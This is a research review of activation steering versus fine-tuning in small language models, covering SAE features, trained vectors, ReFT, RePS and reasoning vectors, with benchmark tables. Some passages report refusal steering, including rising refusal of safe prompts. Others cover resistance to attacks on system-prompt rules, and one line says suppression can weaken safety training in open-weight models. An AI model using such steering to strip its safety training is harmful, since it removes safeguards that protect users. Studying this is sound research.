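| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature amplified | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower | – | – | 1.55 | 1.67 |

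The feature's overall score was 0.44. It would have been 1.00, the harmonic mean of 1.03, 1.35 and 0.78, if every answer had been average in all three respects. The score was lower because the good marks fell on different answers. Many answers either were fluent but didn't mention the tower, or mentioned it but became incoherent. This would be expected if each request has its own narrow range of useful strengths, and a fixed strength is too weak for some requests and too strong for others.

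Several adjustments helped a little. Clamping the feature put the concept into more answers than adding to it did, with no loss of fluency, whereas *AxBench* had found addition better for the Gemma models. Sampling more conservatively and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent. *AxBench* had decided against a repetition penalty because ordinary users do not normally set one. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once, with a search procedure to balance their strengths, was only slightly better than steering one.

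Fine-tuning does not have this problem in the same form, because the size of the change it makes can depend on the request. Its training examples cover many requests, and training penalises the model on each one where the concept is missing or the text is unlikely. Steering a feature at a fixed strength applies the same strength to every request.

### SAE steering and full fine-tuning at 2 billion parameters

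Most of the improvements to SAE steering since *AxBench* have been reported for Gemma-2-9B. Stanford NLP's list of steering scores includes two later SAE methods, both with results for that model only. The only SAE entries for Gemma-2-2B are still the original ones, and its newer entries are for other techniques. One of these, RePS, trains its vectors on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and scores 0.756 at layer 10 and 0.606 at layer 20.

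The closest figure to an updated SAE score comes from Wang, Hu and colleagues' SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which scored 0.233 when they selected features by output score. If their own selection method achieved its average gain of 52.5% on this model, the score would be about 0.36. Feature selection raises both figures, and neither run included full fine-tuning.

On the larger model, Arad and colleagues raised the published score by a factor of 2.9 at one layer and 3.4 at the other. A more optimistic assumption is that these gains would carry over in full to the small model, raising its scores from 0.177 and 0.151 to about 0.51. That would still be below 0.637 and 0.714, though no longer by much, and would equal ReFT-r1's score at layer 20. However, the 0.233 measured at this model size suggests that the true value is lower.

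Full fine-tuning is better than SAE steering at making a 2-billion-parameter model talk about a given topic. When features are chosen by their labels alone, the advantage is around fourfold. With well-chosen features it is probably closer to two- or threefold, but that estimate combines results from different layers, concepts and SAEs. Measuring it directly would require fully fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on a few dozen of the concepts that have good features, steering with those features at carefully chosen strengths, and testing both the fine-tuned and the steered model on arithmetic.

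## Interventions trained by gradient

In *AxBench*, LoReFT scored about as well as full fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B without changing the model's weights. Like all steering methods, LoReFT and similar methods edit activations, but they learn the edit from examples by gradient descent, so they don't require finding a feature first.

### Training a vector through a frozen model

The researcher picks a layer, creates a vector v filled with zeros, and adds it to the residual stream there at every token. Training then runs as in full fine-tuning, with the same loss, except that the backward pass stops at the layer with v and the optimizer changes nothing but v. Because v enters at every token, its gradient is a sum over tokens:

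∂L/∂v = Σ ∂L/∂xₜ

where xₜ is the stream at token t in that layer.

The easiest case to picture is a vector added after the last layer. Leaving normalisation aside, each training step pushes v toward the average, over answer tokens, of

w_correct − Σ pₖwₖ

Here w_correct is the vocabulary vector of the correct next token, and the sum is the average of all the vocabulary vectors, weighted by the model's probabilities pₖ. So v moves toward the vectors of tokens to which the model gave too little probability. At earlier layers the gradient also depends on how later layers process v. Difference in means doesn't account for this, since it measures how activations differ between two sets of texts whether or not the difference affects the output.

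At 16 bytes per trained number, a vector for Gemma-2-2B needs about 37 KB of memory, compared with 42 GB for all the weights. The frozen weights still take up 5.2 GB, and the backward pass still needs the activations of every layer above v.

Bao and colleagues note that earlier work trained v at one strength and varied the strength only after training. Some newer methods draw a random strength at each training step, which improves the results and makes them less variable.

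### LoReFT and ReFT-r1

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) lets the edit depend on the token. LoReFT, its strongest variant, computes

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of the matrix R are orthogonal unit vectors, so Rh lists the strengths of h along r directions. The method learns to compute r new strengths, Wh + b, from the same activation, and the formula replaces the old strengths with the new ones.

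With r = 1, LoReFT is clamping with a target value that depends on the token. If x = (3, 1, 2) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as before, and training has produced the rule "1.5 times the third entry, plus 1", the target is 4. The strength is 2.6, so LoReFT adds 1.4u and gives (3.84, 2.12, 2). On a token whose third entry is 0, the same rule would clamp the strength to 1.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used LoReFT with rank 4 in four layers, which is about 74,000 trained parameters for Gemma-2-2B. LoReFT edits the hidden states of the prompt's tokens only, so it affects the answer through attention.

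ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, trains one direction w to do two jobs, detecting a concept and steering toward it. The detector's reading at token t is

aₜ = ReLU(w · hₜ)

During training, the software averages the k highest readings in a text and adds the vector w, scaled by that average, to the stream. The loss is the usual one plus a penalty on all the other readings. The vector can therefore steer only if it also detects the concept in a few places. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that this mechanism exists only during training. Afterwards, w works like any other steering vector.

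Using one vector for both detection and steering is convenient but may weaken steering. At the two test layers of Gemma-2-2B, a plain vector that Wu and colleagues trained with the ordinary loss scored 0.663 and 0.568 on steering, compared with 0.633 and 0.509 for ReFT-r1. They also varied the steering strength while training the plain vector, so the detector may not explain the gap.

### Learning from preferences

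All of these methods train on examples of good answers. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed training instead on pairs of answers, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite.

Cao and colleagues had noticed a problem with difference in means. A common version of the method appends each answer's letter in turn to a multiple-choice question, then takes the difference between the activations at those letters. These activations reflect which option is in the text, which is not necessarily what the model will do next. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had to decide whether to report a find of buried gold. Cao and colleagues appended the letter for keeping it secretly and added the vector for wealth-seeking, but the model still recommended honesty.

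Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), trains the vector on the probabilities of whole answers. Let y⁺ be the answer with the behaviour, y⁻ the one without it, p the original model's probability and p_v the probability with v added. Define

g(v) = log(p_v(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − log(p_v(y⁻)/p(y⁻))

which measures how far v has shifted the balance toward y⁺. At each step the software draws d = 1 or d = −1 at random and lowers the loss

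−log σ(dβ g(dv))

where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. When d is 1, adding v has to favour y⁺. When d is −1, subtracting v has to favour y⁻. One vector thus learns amplification and suppression together.

BiPO does badly on *AxBench* concepts. Wu and colleagues suspect that it stays too close to the original model. This could happen because the loss can nearly vanish while the model still favors an ordinary answer. Suppose an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge starts out e⁵⁰ times less likely than an ordinary one. With their β of 0.1, a vector that closes 40 of those 50 log units gives σ(0.1 × 40) = σ(4) ≈ 0.98, so the loss is almost zero and training nearly stops, even though the ordinary answer is still e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely.

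Their replacement, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison with the original model. For amplification it raises

Δ⁺ = β⁺ · log p_v(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log p_v(y⁻)/|y⁻|

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The weight β⁺ is log p(y⁻) − log p(y⁺) under the original model, or 1 if that is larger. In the bridge example it is 50, so training keeps pushing until the unlikely answer becomes likely. For suppression, RePS removes the stream's projection on v wherever it is positive, and trains the model to prefer y⁻ in that state.

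### Forms and estimators

Each of these methods combines a form, which is the kind of change made, with an estimator, which is the way of fitting that change to data. These terms are from the title of *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, which Hewitt cites in support of vectors fitted by gradient. The form can be a vector, a LoReFT edit, LoRA or a change to every weight. The estimator can be difference in means, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, a preference loss or reinforcement learning.

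Wu and colleagues trained three forms of intervention with three estimators, so either can be varied while the other is held fixed. Scores are on the *AxBench* scale from 0 to 2. The Gemma 2 scores (2 and 9 billion parameters) are averages over two layers, and the last two columns are for Gemma 3.

| Form | Estimator | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | BiPO | 0.19 | 0.20 | – | – |
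| Vector | Ordinary loss | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector | RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoReFT | Ordinary loss | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| LoRA | Ordinary loss | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Prompting | – | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |

The score depends heavily on how the intervention is estimated. Difference in means produces an intervention of the same form as those in the first three rows, but it averaged 0.24 on the smallest model, while a vector trained with the ordinary loss scored 0.62. Training by gradient doesn't always help, since BiPO scored lower than difference in means.

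With RePS as the estimator throughout, the richer forms did better on the 2-billion-parameter model and worse on the two largest. Wu and colleagues think that a longer search for settings might have helped LoRA and LoReFT there, although they already ran 168 trials for each combination on the Gemma 3 models. (The jump in scores from 9 to 12 billion is hard to interpret, because the Gemma 3 tests used fewer concepts and allowed answers six times as long.)

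Full fine-tuning averaged 0.68 on the small model, though on only 20 concepts. A RePS vector averaged the same with about a millionth as many trained parameters, so the large gap between full fine-tuning and difference in means came mostly from the estimator. This does not show that the two forms of intervention are equal, because full fine-tuning used the ordinary loss and might well improve with RePS, as LoRA did (from 0.72 to 0.80). Xu and colleagues trained direct weight changes, LoRA and vectors each with the ordinary loss and with RePS, but their weight changes covered a single matrix, not the whole model.

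Training vectors to suppress a concept as well as amplify it improved suppression only on the larger models. Wu and colleagues gave the models requests that invite a concept and subtracted its vector to keep the concept out. On Gemma-2-2B, RePS vectors and vectors trained only for amplification both averaged 1.07, well below the 1.40 for an instruction to avoid the concept. At 27 billion parameters, RePS vectors averaged 1.03, compared with 0.94 for those trained only for amplification.

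Vectors work better than prompting when the user tries to talk the model out of its instructions. On the 12-billion-parameter model, with 20 rules of the kind found in system prompts, prompting scored at most 0.43 under such attacks and the RePS vector scored 0.87. Larger models were easier to attack this way, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Two-way training did help against these attacks on Gemma-2-2B, where the RePS vectors scored 0.81 and 0.56 at the two layers and vectors trained with the ordinary loss scored 0.75 and 0.43.

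### A small network that sets SAE features

Feature steering with reinforcement learning, which *The Anatomy of Alignment* introduced in September 2025, uses gradient descent but keeps the directions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A network of one layer, the adapter, reads the activation x and computes an amount to add to every feature:

v = ReLU(Wx + b)

f′ = f + v

The software decodes f′ and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error. The adapter learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and a penalty on the size of v keeps most of its entries at zero. Despite the method's name, the loss (SimPO) uses a fixed set of answers rather than ones the model generates during training.

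Because ReLU never outputs a negative number, the adapter can only amplify features. To suppress a behaviour, it has to amplify features that work against it. The adapter is also fairly large. With about 65,000 features and 2,304 inputs, it has 151 million trained parameters, nearly 6% as many as Gemma-2-2B itself.

The experiment's control is the same Gemma-2-2B chat model, fully fine-tuned with the same loss on the same data. On held-out pairs, full fine-tuning reached a loss of 2.19 and the adapter reached 2.73. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

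| Gemma-2-2B, chat version | General knowledge (MMLU) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.1 | 55.8 | 53.2 |
| SAE adapter | 38.1 | 58.5 | 30.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.3 | 61.4 | 4.4 |

The adapter preserved over half of the model's arithmetic ability, while full fine-tuning destroyed nearly all of it, but the adapter also improved the model less. It produced 49% of full fine-tuning's gain in truthfulness and 40% of its gain in knowledge, with 47% of its decline in arithmetic. One would expect roughly the same results from stopping full fine-tuning halfway. Showing that the adapter causes a smaller decline in arithmetic for the same gains would require stopping full fine-tuning at a loss of 2.73 and then testing the model's arithmetic.

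The gain in knowledge is also doubtful. The unsteered model started at 30%, close to guessing, but Bao and colleagues measured 54% for it on a short version of the same test. This suggests that the low starting score came from a problem with the format of the answers. If so, preference training would have fixed the format without teaching the model new facts.

The adapter added to about 930 features per token on average, or 1.4% of the SAE. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions. Compared with the features normally active, those the adapter used included relatively more about style and formatting (by 2 to 4%) and fewer about ethics, safety and honesty (by 5 to 11%). *The Anatomy of Alignment* concludes that preference training rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality.

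That may be true, but on prompts with their preferred answers, the share of style features rose only from 24.4% to about 25.1%. The sorting was also much less reliable for alignment features (a correlation of 0.45 with human labels) than for style features (0.76). The features that the adapter used most often concern such things as administrative geography and licence notices in source code, and have no apparent theme.

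### Vectors trained to reason

Using reinforcement learning to improve a model's mathematics is a harder test of steering than getting the model to mention a topic. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector for each layer of a frozen model and compared the result with reinforcement learning on all the weights.

For each problem, the model writes several solutions. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it has the correct answer in the required box and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that problem's solutions. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then changes the vectors to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

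The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six sets of mathematical problems.

| Model | Numbers trained (vectors) | Untrained | Vectors | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43,000 | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43,000 | 18.1 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (for comparison) | 100,000 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (for comparison) | 131,000 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
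| Qwen2.5-14B (for comparison) | 245,000 | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |

On both small models, the vectors matched full fine-tuning with about 0.003% as many trained parameters. The only clear exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the vectors achieved about 70% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

The untrained scores are suspiciously low, however. On MATH500, one of the six sets, Sinii and colleagues report 0.9% for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports 39.1% for the same model, with a language model grading the answers. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the model learning to put its answer in a box. Measured from 39.1%, the vectors would still achieve 95% of full training's improvement, with a final score of 57.5% against 58.4%.

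The problem is worse for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Its untrained score on MATH500 is 32.2% in one paper and 66.5% in the other, and after training it reaches 70.8% with vectors and 70.1% with all weights. The prompts and settings differ, so we can't calculate the gain from training by subtracting one score from another. But if 66.5% is closer to the model's true untrained score, neither method taught it much, and their similar results are little evidence of what vectors can do.

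In a second comparison, Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K or MATH, two older problem sets, and the vectors did less well. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, full training beat the vectors by 4 to 7 percentage points in all four combinations of training and test set. A rank-4 LoRA, which lets the added vector vary from token to token, came within 2 points of full training each time.

On the plain Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors scored 5 points lower than full training on GSM8K but 7 points higher on MATH. The MATH advantage probably reflects a poor baseline, because full training reached only 44.5% on MATH, compared with 58.4% on MATH500 in the main experiment.

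Training vectors this way takes more computation than the small number of trained values suggests, because the model still has to write all the solutions. The Qwen2.5-1.5B runs took about 9 hours on 16 H100 processors. For the 14-billion-parameter model, training vectors did reduce the optimizer's memory from 13.8 GB to 240 kilobytes, and the time spent copying updated parameters to the software that writes the solutions from 52 minutes to 34 seconds per pass through the data. *Label-free steering* (2026) trains vectors without correct answers in models with 7 billion parameters. Its text model is trained and tested on the same 500 problems, so the scores don't show how well the vectors would work on new ones.

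In a follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained such a vector at one layer at a time in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half the gap to full training, and its main effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Presumably, answers that begin this way tend to set out their steps.

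The vector one layer earlier did better. It worked mostly through the last MLP block, favouring words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too soon.

The follow-up also transferred vectors between related models, including small ones. Vectors trained on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its chat version 94% of the gain that the chat version's own vectors gave. Transfer from the chat version to the base model gave only 38%, and transfer from the base model to the mathematical version gave 36%. Vectors can therefore still work after some further training of the model, but it seems wise to retest them each time.

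### Steering a base model like its reasoning version

Venhoff and colleagues used trained vectors to study what a reasoning model has learned that its base model lacks. They first trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 features on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Each feature corresponds to a type of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result. Then they ran the reasoning model's solutions through the base model, found the tokens where the two models would continue differently, and labelled each with its most active feature. For each label, they trained one vector that makes the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token, along with a small network that sets the strength.

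Both models run side by side on each new problem. The software keeps the next token if they agree on it, and otherwise adds the vector for the current type of step to the base model. The table gives the accuracy of this hybrid for the small models.

| Base model | Training of the reasoning model | Test | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 |
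| | | MATH500 | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 |
| | | MATH500 | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Imitating a stronger model | GSM8K | 74.0 | 73.5 | 90.8 |
| | | MATH500 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 |

Across nine pairs of models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from imitation, or distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches new ones. They argue that the difference must lie in the vectors because the two kinds of reasoning model perform about equally well. At 1.5 billion parameters, however, the distilled model scores 93.4% on MATH500 and the one trained by reinforcement learning scores 58.6%. The two come close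 to equal performance at 32 billion, where both start from the same base model, and there the hybrids recovered 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 15% of the gain from distillation.

Both the choice of vectors and the choice of tokens to steer matter. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full procedure recovered about 77% of the gain. The hybrid did worse than the base model when it used random vectors of the same length (−28%) or when the software steered at random tokens (−8%).

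The hybrid cannot replace full fine-tuning, because it needs the fully trained model at every token to determine where and how to steer. The software steered only 5 to 9% of tokens in the small models trained by reinforcement learning, but it relied on the trained model's disagreements to select them.

A result from a few months earlier seems to conflict with this one. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted one vector for backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning to try another) from the activations of a base model, and one from those of its reasoning version. The two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and both made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had that effect on the base model. The conflict may be due to how the vectors were obtained, since these came from activations, while Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs on the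 output they wanted from the base model.

### Directions without a label

A trained vector comes with the loss that produced it but, unlike an SAE feature, has no description to test. To interpret their vectors, Sinii and colleagues took the 50 tokens closest to each one and asked a language model, o3, to group them by topic. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vector at layer 17 was close to words about correctness, the one at layer 30 to "because" and "however", and the one at layer 2 to programming terms and names such as Pelosi and Switzerland.

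Sinii and colleagues suggest that programming resembles formal mathematics and that word problems contain names. Similar explanations would be easy to invent for almost any list of tokens, so a useful control would be to have o3 group the tokens nearest to random vectors. They acknowledge that the comparison with tokens also skips all the later layers. This omission matters most at layer 2.

There may be no single vector to interpret. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that adding a component at right angles to a steering vector preserved 95 to 100% of its effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, however, found that new vectors trained at right angles to the original at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B did not match its performance. These findings are compatible, because adding to a vector is a milder change than replacing it.

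The role of "To" became clear only because someone ran the model with that word and no vector. Without that experiment, researchers could easily have mistaken a gain of more than ten points for a deeper change in how the model reasons. Full fine-tuning of a model that size makes the problem much larger, because it changes 7.6 billion parameters instead of a few thousand.

Training only the strengths, and not the directions, avoids some of this. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) learns only the numbers by which to multiply activation vectors that the model already computes. Its loss trains the edit to change a wrong answer to the right one (such as "France" to "Italy" after "Rome is in") and the reverse, leave other tokens unaffected, and involve as few vectors as possible. The SAE adapter doesn't meet the last requirement in practice. Each direction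 it uses has a description, but it uses an average of 930 directions per token, which is too many for the descriptions to amount to an explanation.

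## Trials on ordinary tasks: gains and side effects

Making a model mention a topic, such as the Eiffel Tower, is a good test of control, but few people want a model that does so in every conversation. Amplifying features would be more useful if it could raise scores on ordinary tests without harming the model's other abilities. Several groups have tried this in small models with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and two of them also fine-tuned the same models.

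### Choosing features by correct answers

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, choose features without contrasting texts or labels. Their small model is Gemma-2-2B. It answers up to 4,000 questions from a test's training set while the software records how active each SAE feature is on the tokens the model writes. For each feature, the software then computes the correlation between its activation z and the outcome y, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

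r = Cov(z, y) / √(Var(z) · Var(y))

The steering strength c is the feature's average activation on the questions the model answered correctly. Suppose a feature has activations of 4, 6 and 5 on three correct answers and 1, 0 and 2 on three wrong ones. Then r is 0.93 and c is 5. The software adds 5 times the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream from the last token of the prompt onward. It does this on every question, so a feature that would already have been at 5 ends up at about 10.

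One version of the method uses only the feature with the highest correlation in the whole model. Another uses the most highly correlated feature from each of 25 layers, and a third keeps only those of the 25 that improve accuracy on a separate validation set. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over several random seeds. MMLU-Pro is a harder form of MMLU with ten options per question, and the HarmBench score is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses.

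| Gemma-2-2B | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.2 | 30.4 | 54.4 | 46.6 |
| One feature | 53.0 | 30.4 | 53.6 | 46.6 |
| One feature per layer | 55.5 | 30.9 | 40.3 | 73.8 |
| Features kept after validation | 54.7 | 30.6 | 53.1 | 66.1 |
| Difference in means | 55.1 | 28.0 | – | 43.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.8 | 35.3 | 47.0 | – |

A single feature achieves very little. With one feature per layer, steering almost matches fine-tuning on MMLU, but so does difference in means.

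The arithmetic score of 40.3 has a standard deviation of 24.4 over three seeds. Two runs near the original 54% and one that fell to about 12% would produce roughly this mean and spread. Cho and colleagues blame the fixed steering vector, because different steps of a solution need different steering.

Fine-tuning also made arithmetic worse. The chat model could already solve more than half the problems in its own way, and GSM8K's reference solutions are terse, so training on them may have replaced its method with a worse one.

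Cho and colleagues probably used full fine-tuning, although their paper doesn't specify whether it was full fine-tuning or LoRA. They trained for one pass over the same examples with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is typical of full fine-tuning, while LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times as high. The conference slides by Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) also describe post-training as a method that "updates every parameter". Cho and colleagues tried fine-tuning on only three tests and only with the small model.

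### The side-effect ratio

Cho and colleagues argue that steering does less damage than fine-tuning for the same gain. Their measure is the side-effect ratio. If steering turns n₋ correct answers into wrong ones and n₊ wrong answers into correct ones, then

ratio = n₋ / (n₋ + n₊)

On MMLU, fine-tuning turned 1,108 correct answers wrong and corrected 1,616 wrong ones, so 41% of the changes were for the worse. Steering one feature per layer changed the correctness of only 879 answers, 21% of them for the worse: about 185 became wrong and about 694 became correct. Both methods gained about 510 correct answers overall, but fine-tuning turned six times as many correct answers wrong.

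The ratio depends on just two quantities. If N is the number of answers whose correctness changed and G is the net gain, then

ratio = ½ (1 − G/N)

A method that gains nothing has a ratio of 0.5. When two methods gain equally, the one that changes fewer answers has the lower ratio. On MMLU-Pro the ratios were much closer, at 0.42 for steering and 0.46 for fine-tuning. Steering again changed far fewer answers, but it also gained far less.

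This is a useful measure of how selectively a method improves results on a test. However, it covers only the test the method is meant to improve, so it would not show whether a fine-tuned model had lost the ability to write French or a steered model had begun to ramble.

Cho and colleagues also took features chosen for one test and used them on another. Features chosen for MMLU raised accuracy from 59.1% to 64.0% on the ambiguous questions of BBQ, a test of social bias, and lowered it from 75.4% to 74.6% on the unambiguous ones. Features chosen for the ambiguous BBQ questions lowered MMLU-Pro accuracy from 14.0% to 11.0%. (MMLU-Pro starts lower here than in the table because the model was free to write something other than an option letter.) All these tests are multiple-choice, and Cho and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models in the same way, so the results don't show which method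 does less damage outside the target task.

### Knowledge or format

Steering may have such a low ratio on MMLU because much of what it fixes is the answer format. Gemma-2-2B sometimes answers with something other than A, B, C or D, which already counts as wrong. Making the model choose a letter can therefore correct some of these answers but can hardly spoil any correct ones.

This can be checked on MMLU-Pro, which Cho and colleagues ran both with and without restricting the model's output to valid option letters. The restriction alone raised the unsteered model's score from 14.0% to about 30%. Steering added 3.6 percentage points without the restriction, or 5.7 when it used features borrowed from MMLU, but only 0.5 under the restriction. Fine-tuning added 4.9 points to the restricted score, about nine times as much as steering, though its results varied a lot between seeds.

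*CorrSteer* (2025) argues the opposite on its project page, that the gain on MMLU comes from knowledge. As proof, it reports an experiment that left out the 11 features whose labels concern structure, such as semicolons and XML. Steering with the other 14, whose labels concern medicine, research or mathematics, kept 89% of the gain.

That conclusion relies on the labels, which are a poor guide to what a feature does when amplified. For example, among the features chosen for HarmBench, one labelled as references to food correlates with refusal at 0.75, slightly more than one labelled "negative sentiments or refusals", at 0.71. A feature with a medical label could easily make the model more likely to answer with a letter. Restricting the model to valid letters is a more direct test, and it removed most of the gain on MMLU-Pro.

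Gains from better formatting still help the user, and steering suits specific faults such as badly formatted answers or the endless loops of Qwen3.5-0.8B. On SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge with short questions, none of the three versions changed the score of 3.8% by more than 0.1 percentage points.

### Refusing more requests

The largest gain in *CorrSteer* is on HarmBench, where steering one feature per layer raised refusals from 46.6% to 73.8%. Cho and colleagues report that the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They checked this with XSTest, which includes 169 safe prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about historical events or figures of speech.

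The table shows what happened in one run as they varied the steering strength. The counts follow from the percentages on the project page.

| Strength (1 = default) | Harmful requests refused, of 280 | Safe prompts refused, of 169 | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 4 | 52.2 |
| 0.25 | 144 | 9 | 52.3 |
| 0.5 | 153 | 16 | 52.3 |
| 1 | 169 | 37 | 52.0 |
| 1.5 | 169 | 62 | 51.4 |
| 2 | 21 | 11 | 49.9 |

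At the default strength, the model refused 39 more harmful requests (a rise of 14 percentage points) and 33 more safe ones (almost 20 points), so most of the effect looks like a general tendency to refuse. A quarter of the default strength gives a better trade-off, with the model refusing 14 more harmful requests and 5 more safe ones.

In the last row, at twice the default strength, the model had largely lost the ability to write a coherent refusal, yet its MMLU score had fallen by only 2.3 points. An MMLU answer is a single token, so researchers who use MMLU to test for side effects can miss nearly all the damage that builds up over a longer text.

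O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) had already found a side effect of this kind in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They amplified an SAE feature for refusal in the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 Mini. The model became more resistant to harmful requests, including attempts spread over several turns, but its scores on general tests fell, even though the questions were harmless. Gemma's MMLU score may have held up better because Cho and colleagues kept each feature near the strength it has in ordinary successful answers.

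Suppression can also weaken safety training in models whose weights are public.

### Mathematics and the word "Since"

Accuracy on arithmetic fell in Cho and colleagues' trial, but they started from a chat model that already writes out its steps. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which often answers a word problem with only a number.

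To find a feature, Xie ran each problem twice, once alone and once after eight worked examples. Xie listed the most active SAE features at the last token of each prompt and kept those that were common with the worked examples but not without them. The difference-in-means method used the same pairs of prompts.

A constant push at layer 20 failed. At a strength of 600 the model wrote "Since Since Since" and never reached an answer. Xie therefore let the strength fall from token to token:

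αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

With α = 600, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the strength is 600 for the first token, 119 for the second, 38 for the third and about 1 for the ninth. The steering thus determines how the answer begins, then fades to almost nothing as the model continues.

The table gives the percentage of problems on which the last number in the answer was correct, for GSM8K and three easier sets of word problems.

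| Gemma-2-2B, base version | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 5.8 | 49.1 | 56.3 | 39.6 |
| Difference in means | 12.1 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 40.3 |
| The word "If" | 15.1 | 43.9 | 54.8 | 38.9 |
| One SAE feature | 16.8 | 52.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 |
| The word "Since" | 16.4 | 53.0 | 66.8 | 42.7 |
| Eight worked examples | 27.2 | 60.9 | 79.6 | 48.3 |

The SAE feature beat difference in means on all four sets and nearly tripled the score on GSM8K. But adding the word "Since" to the end of the prompt had almost exactly the same effect, with differences of half a point or less. Difference in means made the model begin with "If", which is apparently a worse way to start, so the gap between the two steering methods was largely due to the opening word.

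Sinii and colleagues found something similar with the word "To", so when steering improves a base model's mathematics, researchers should always check whether adding a word or two to the prompt would do the same. Here the eight worked examples did much better than either method. Xie didn't fine-tune the model.

Xie also tested instruction following on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, which is too large to count as a small model. The software left the instruction out of the prompt, so steering had to produce the effect the instruction would have had.

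| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | JSON format | All lower case | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 97.6 | 95.6 | 65.5 |
| Best single SAE feature | 43.9 | 92.2 | 81.6 |
| Instruction in the prompt | – | 80.0 | 70.1 |

Neither method wins consistently. For JSON, a format for structured data, one of the three features with suitable labels reached 43.9% and another reached 0%, while simply adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.1%. The best feature for capitals had a label about rules in user agreements. (These contain a lot of capital letters, so the label may be less odd than it looks.)

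SAE steering failed when the instruction was to include a particular word. The most active features were nearly the same with and without that instruction, so there were no distinguishing features to select. This is a limit of using a fixed list of features, since an SAE has no feature for "mention the word in the instruction". Fine-tuning could teach that rule because it can change how attention copies words from the prompt.

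### Choosing the language of the answer

The language of a text should be an easy target for steering. It affects almost every token, and every training document is in effect a labelled example of its language. The language of the output is also easy to score.

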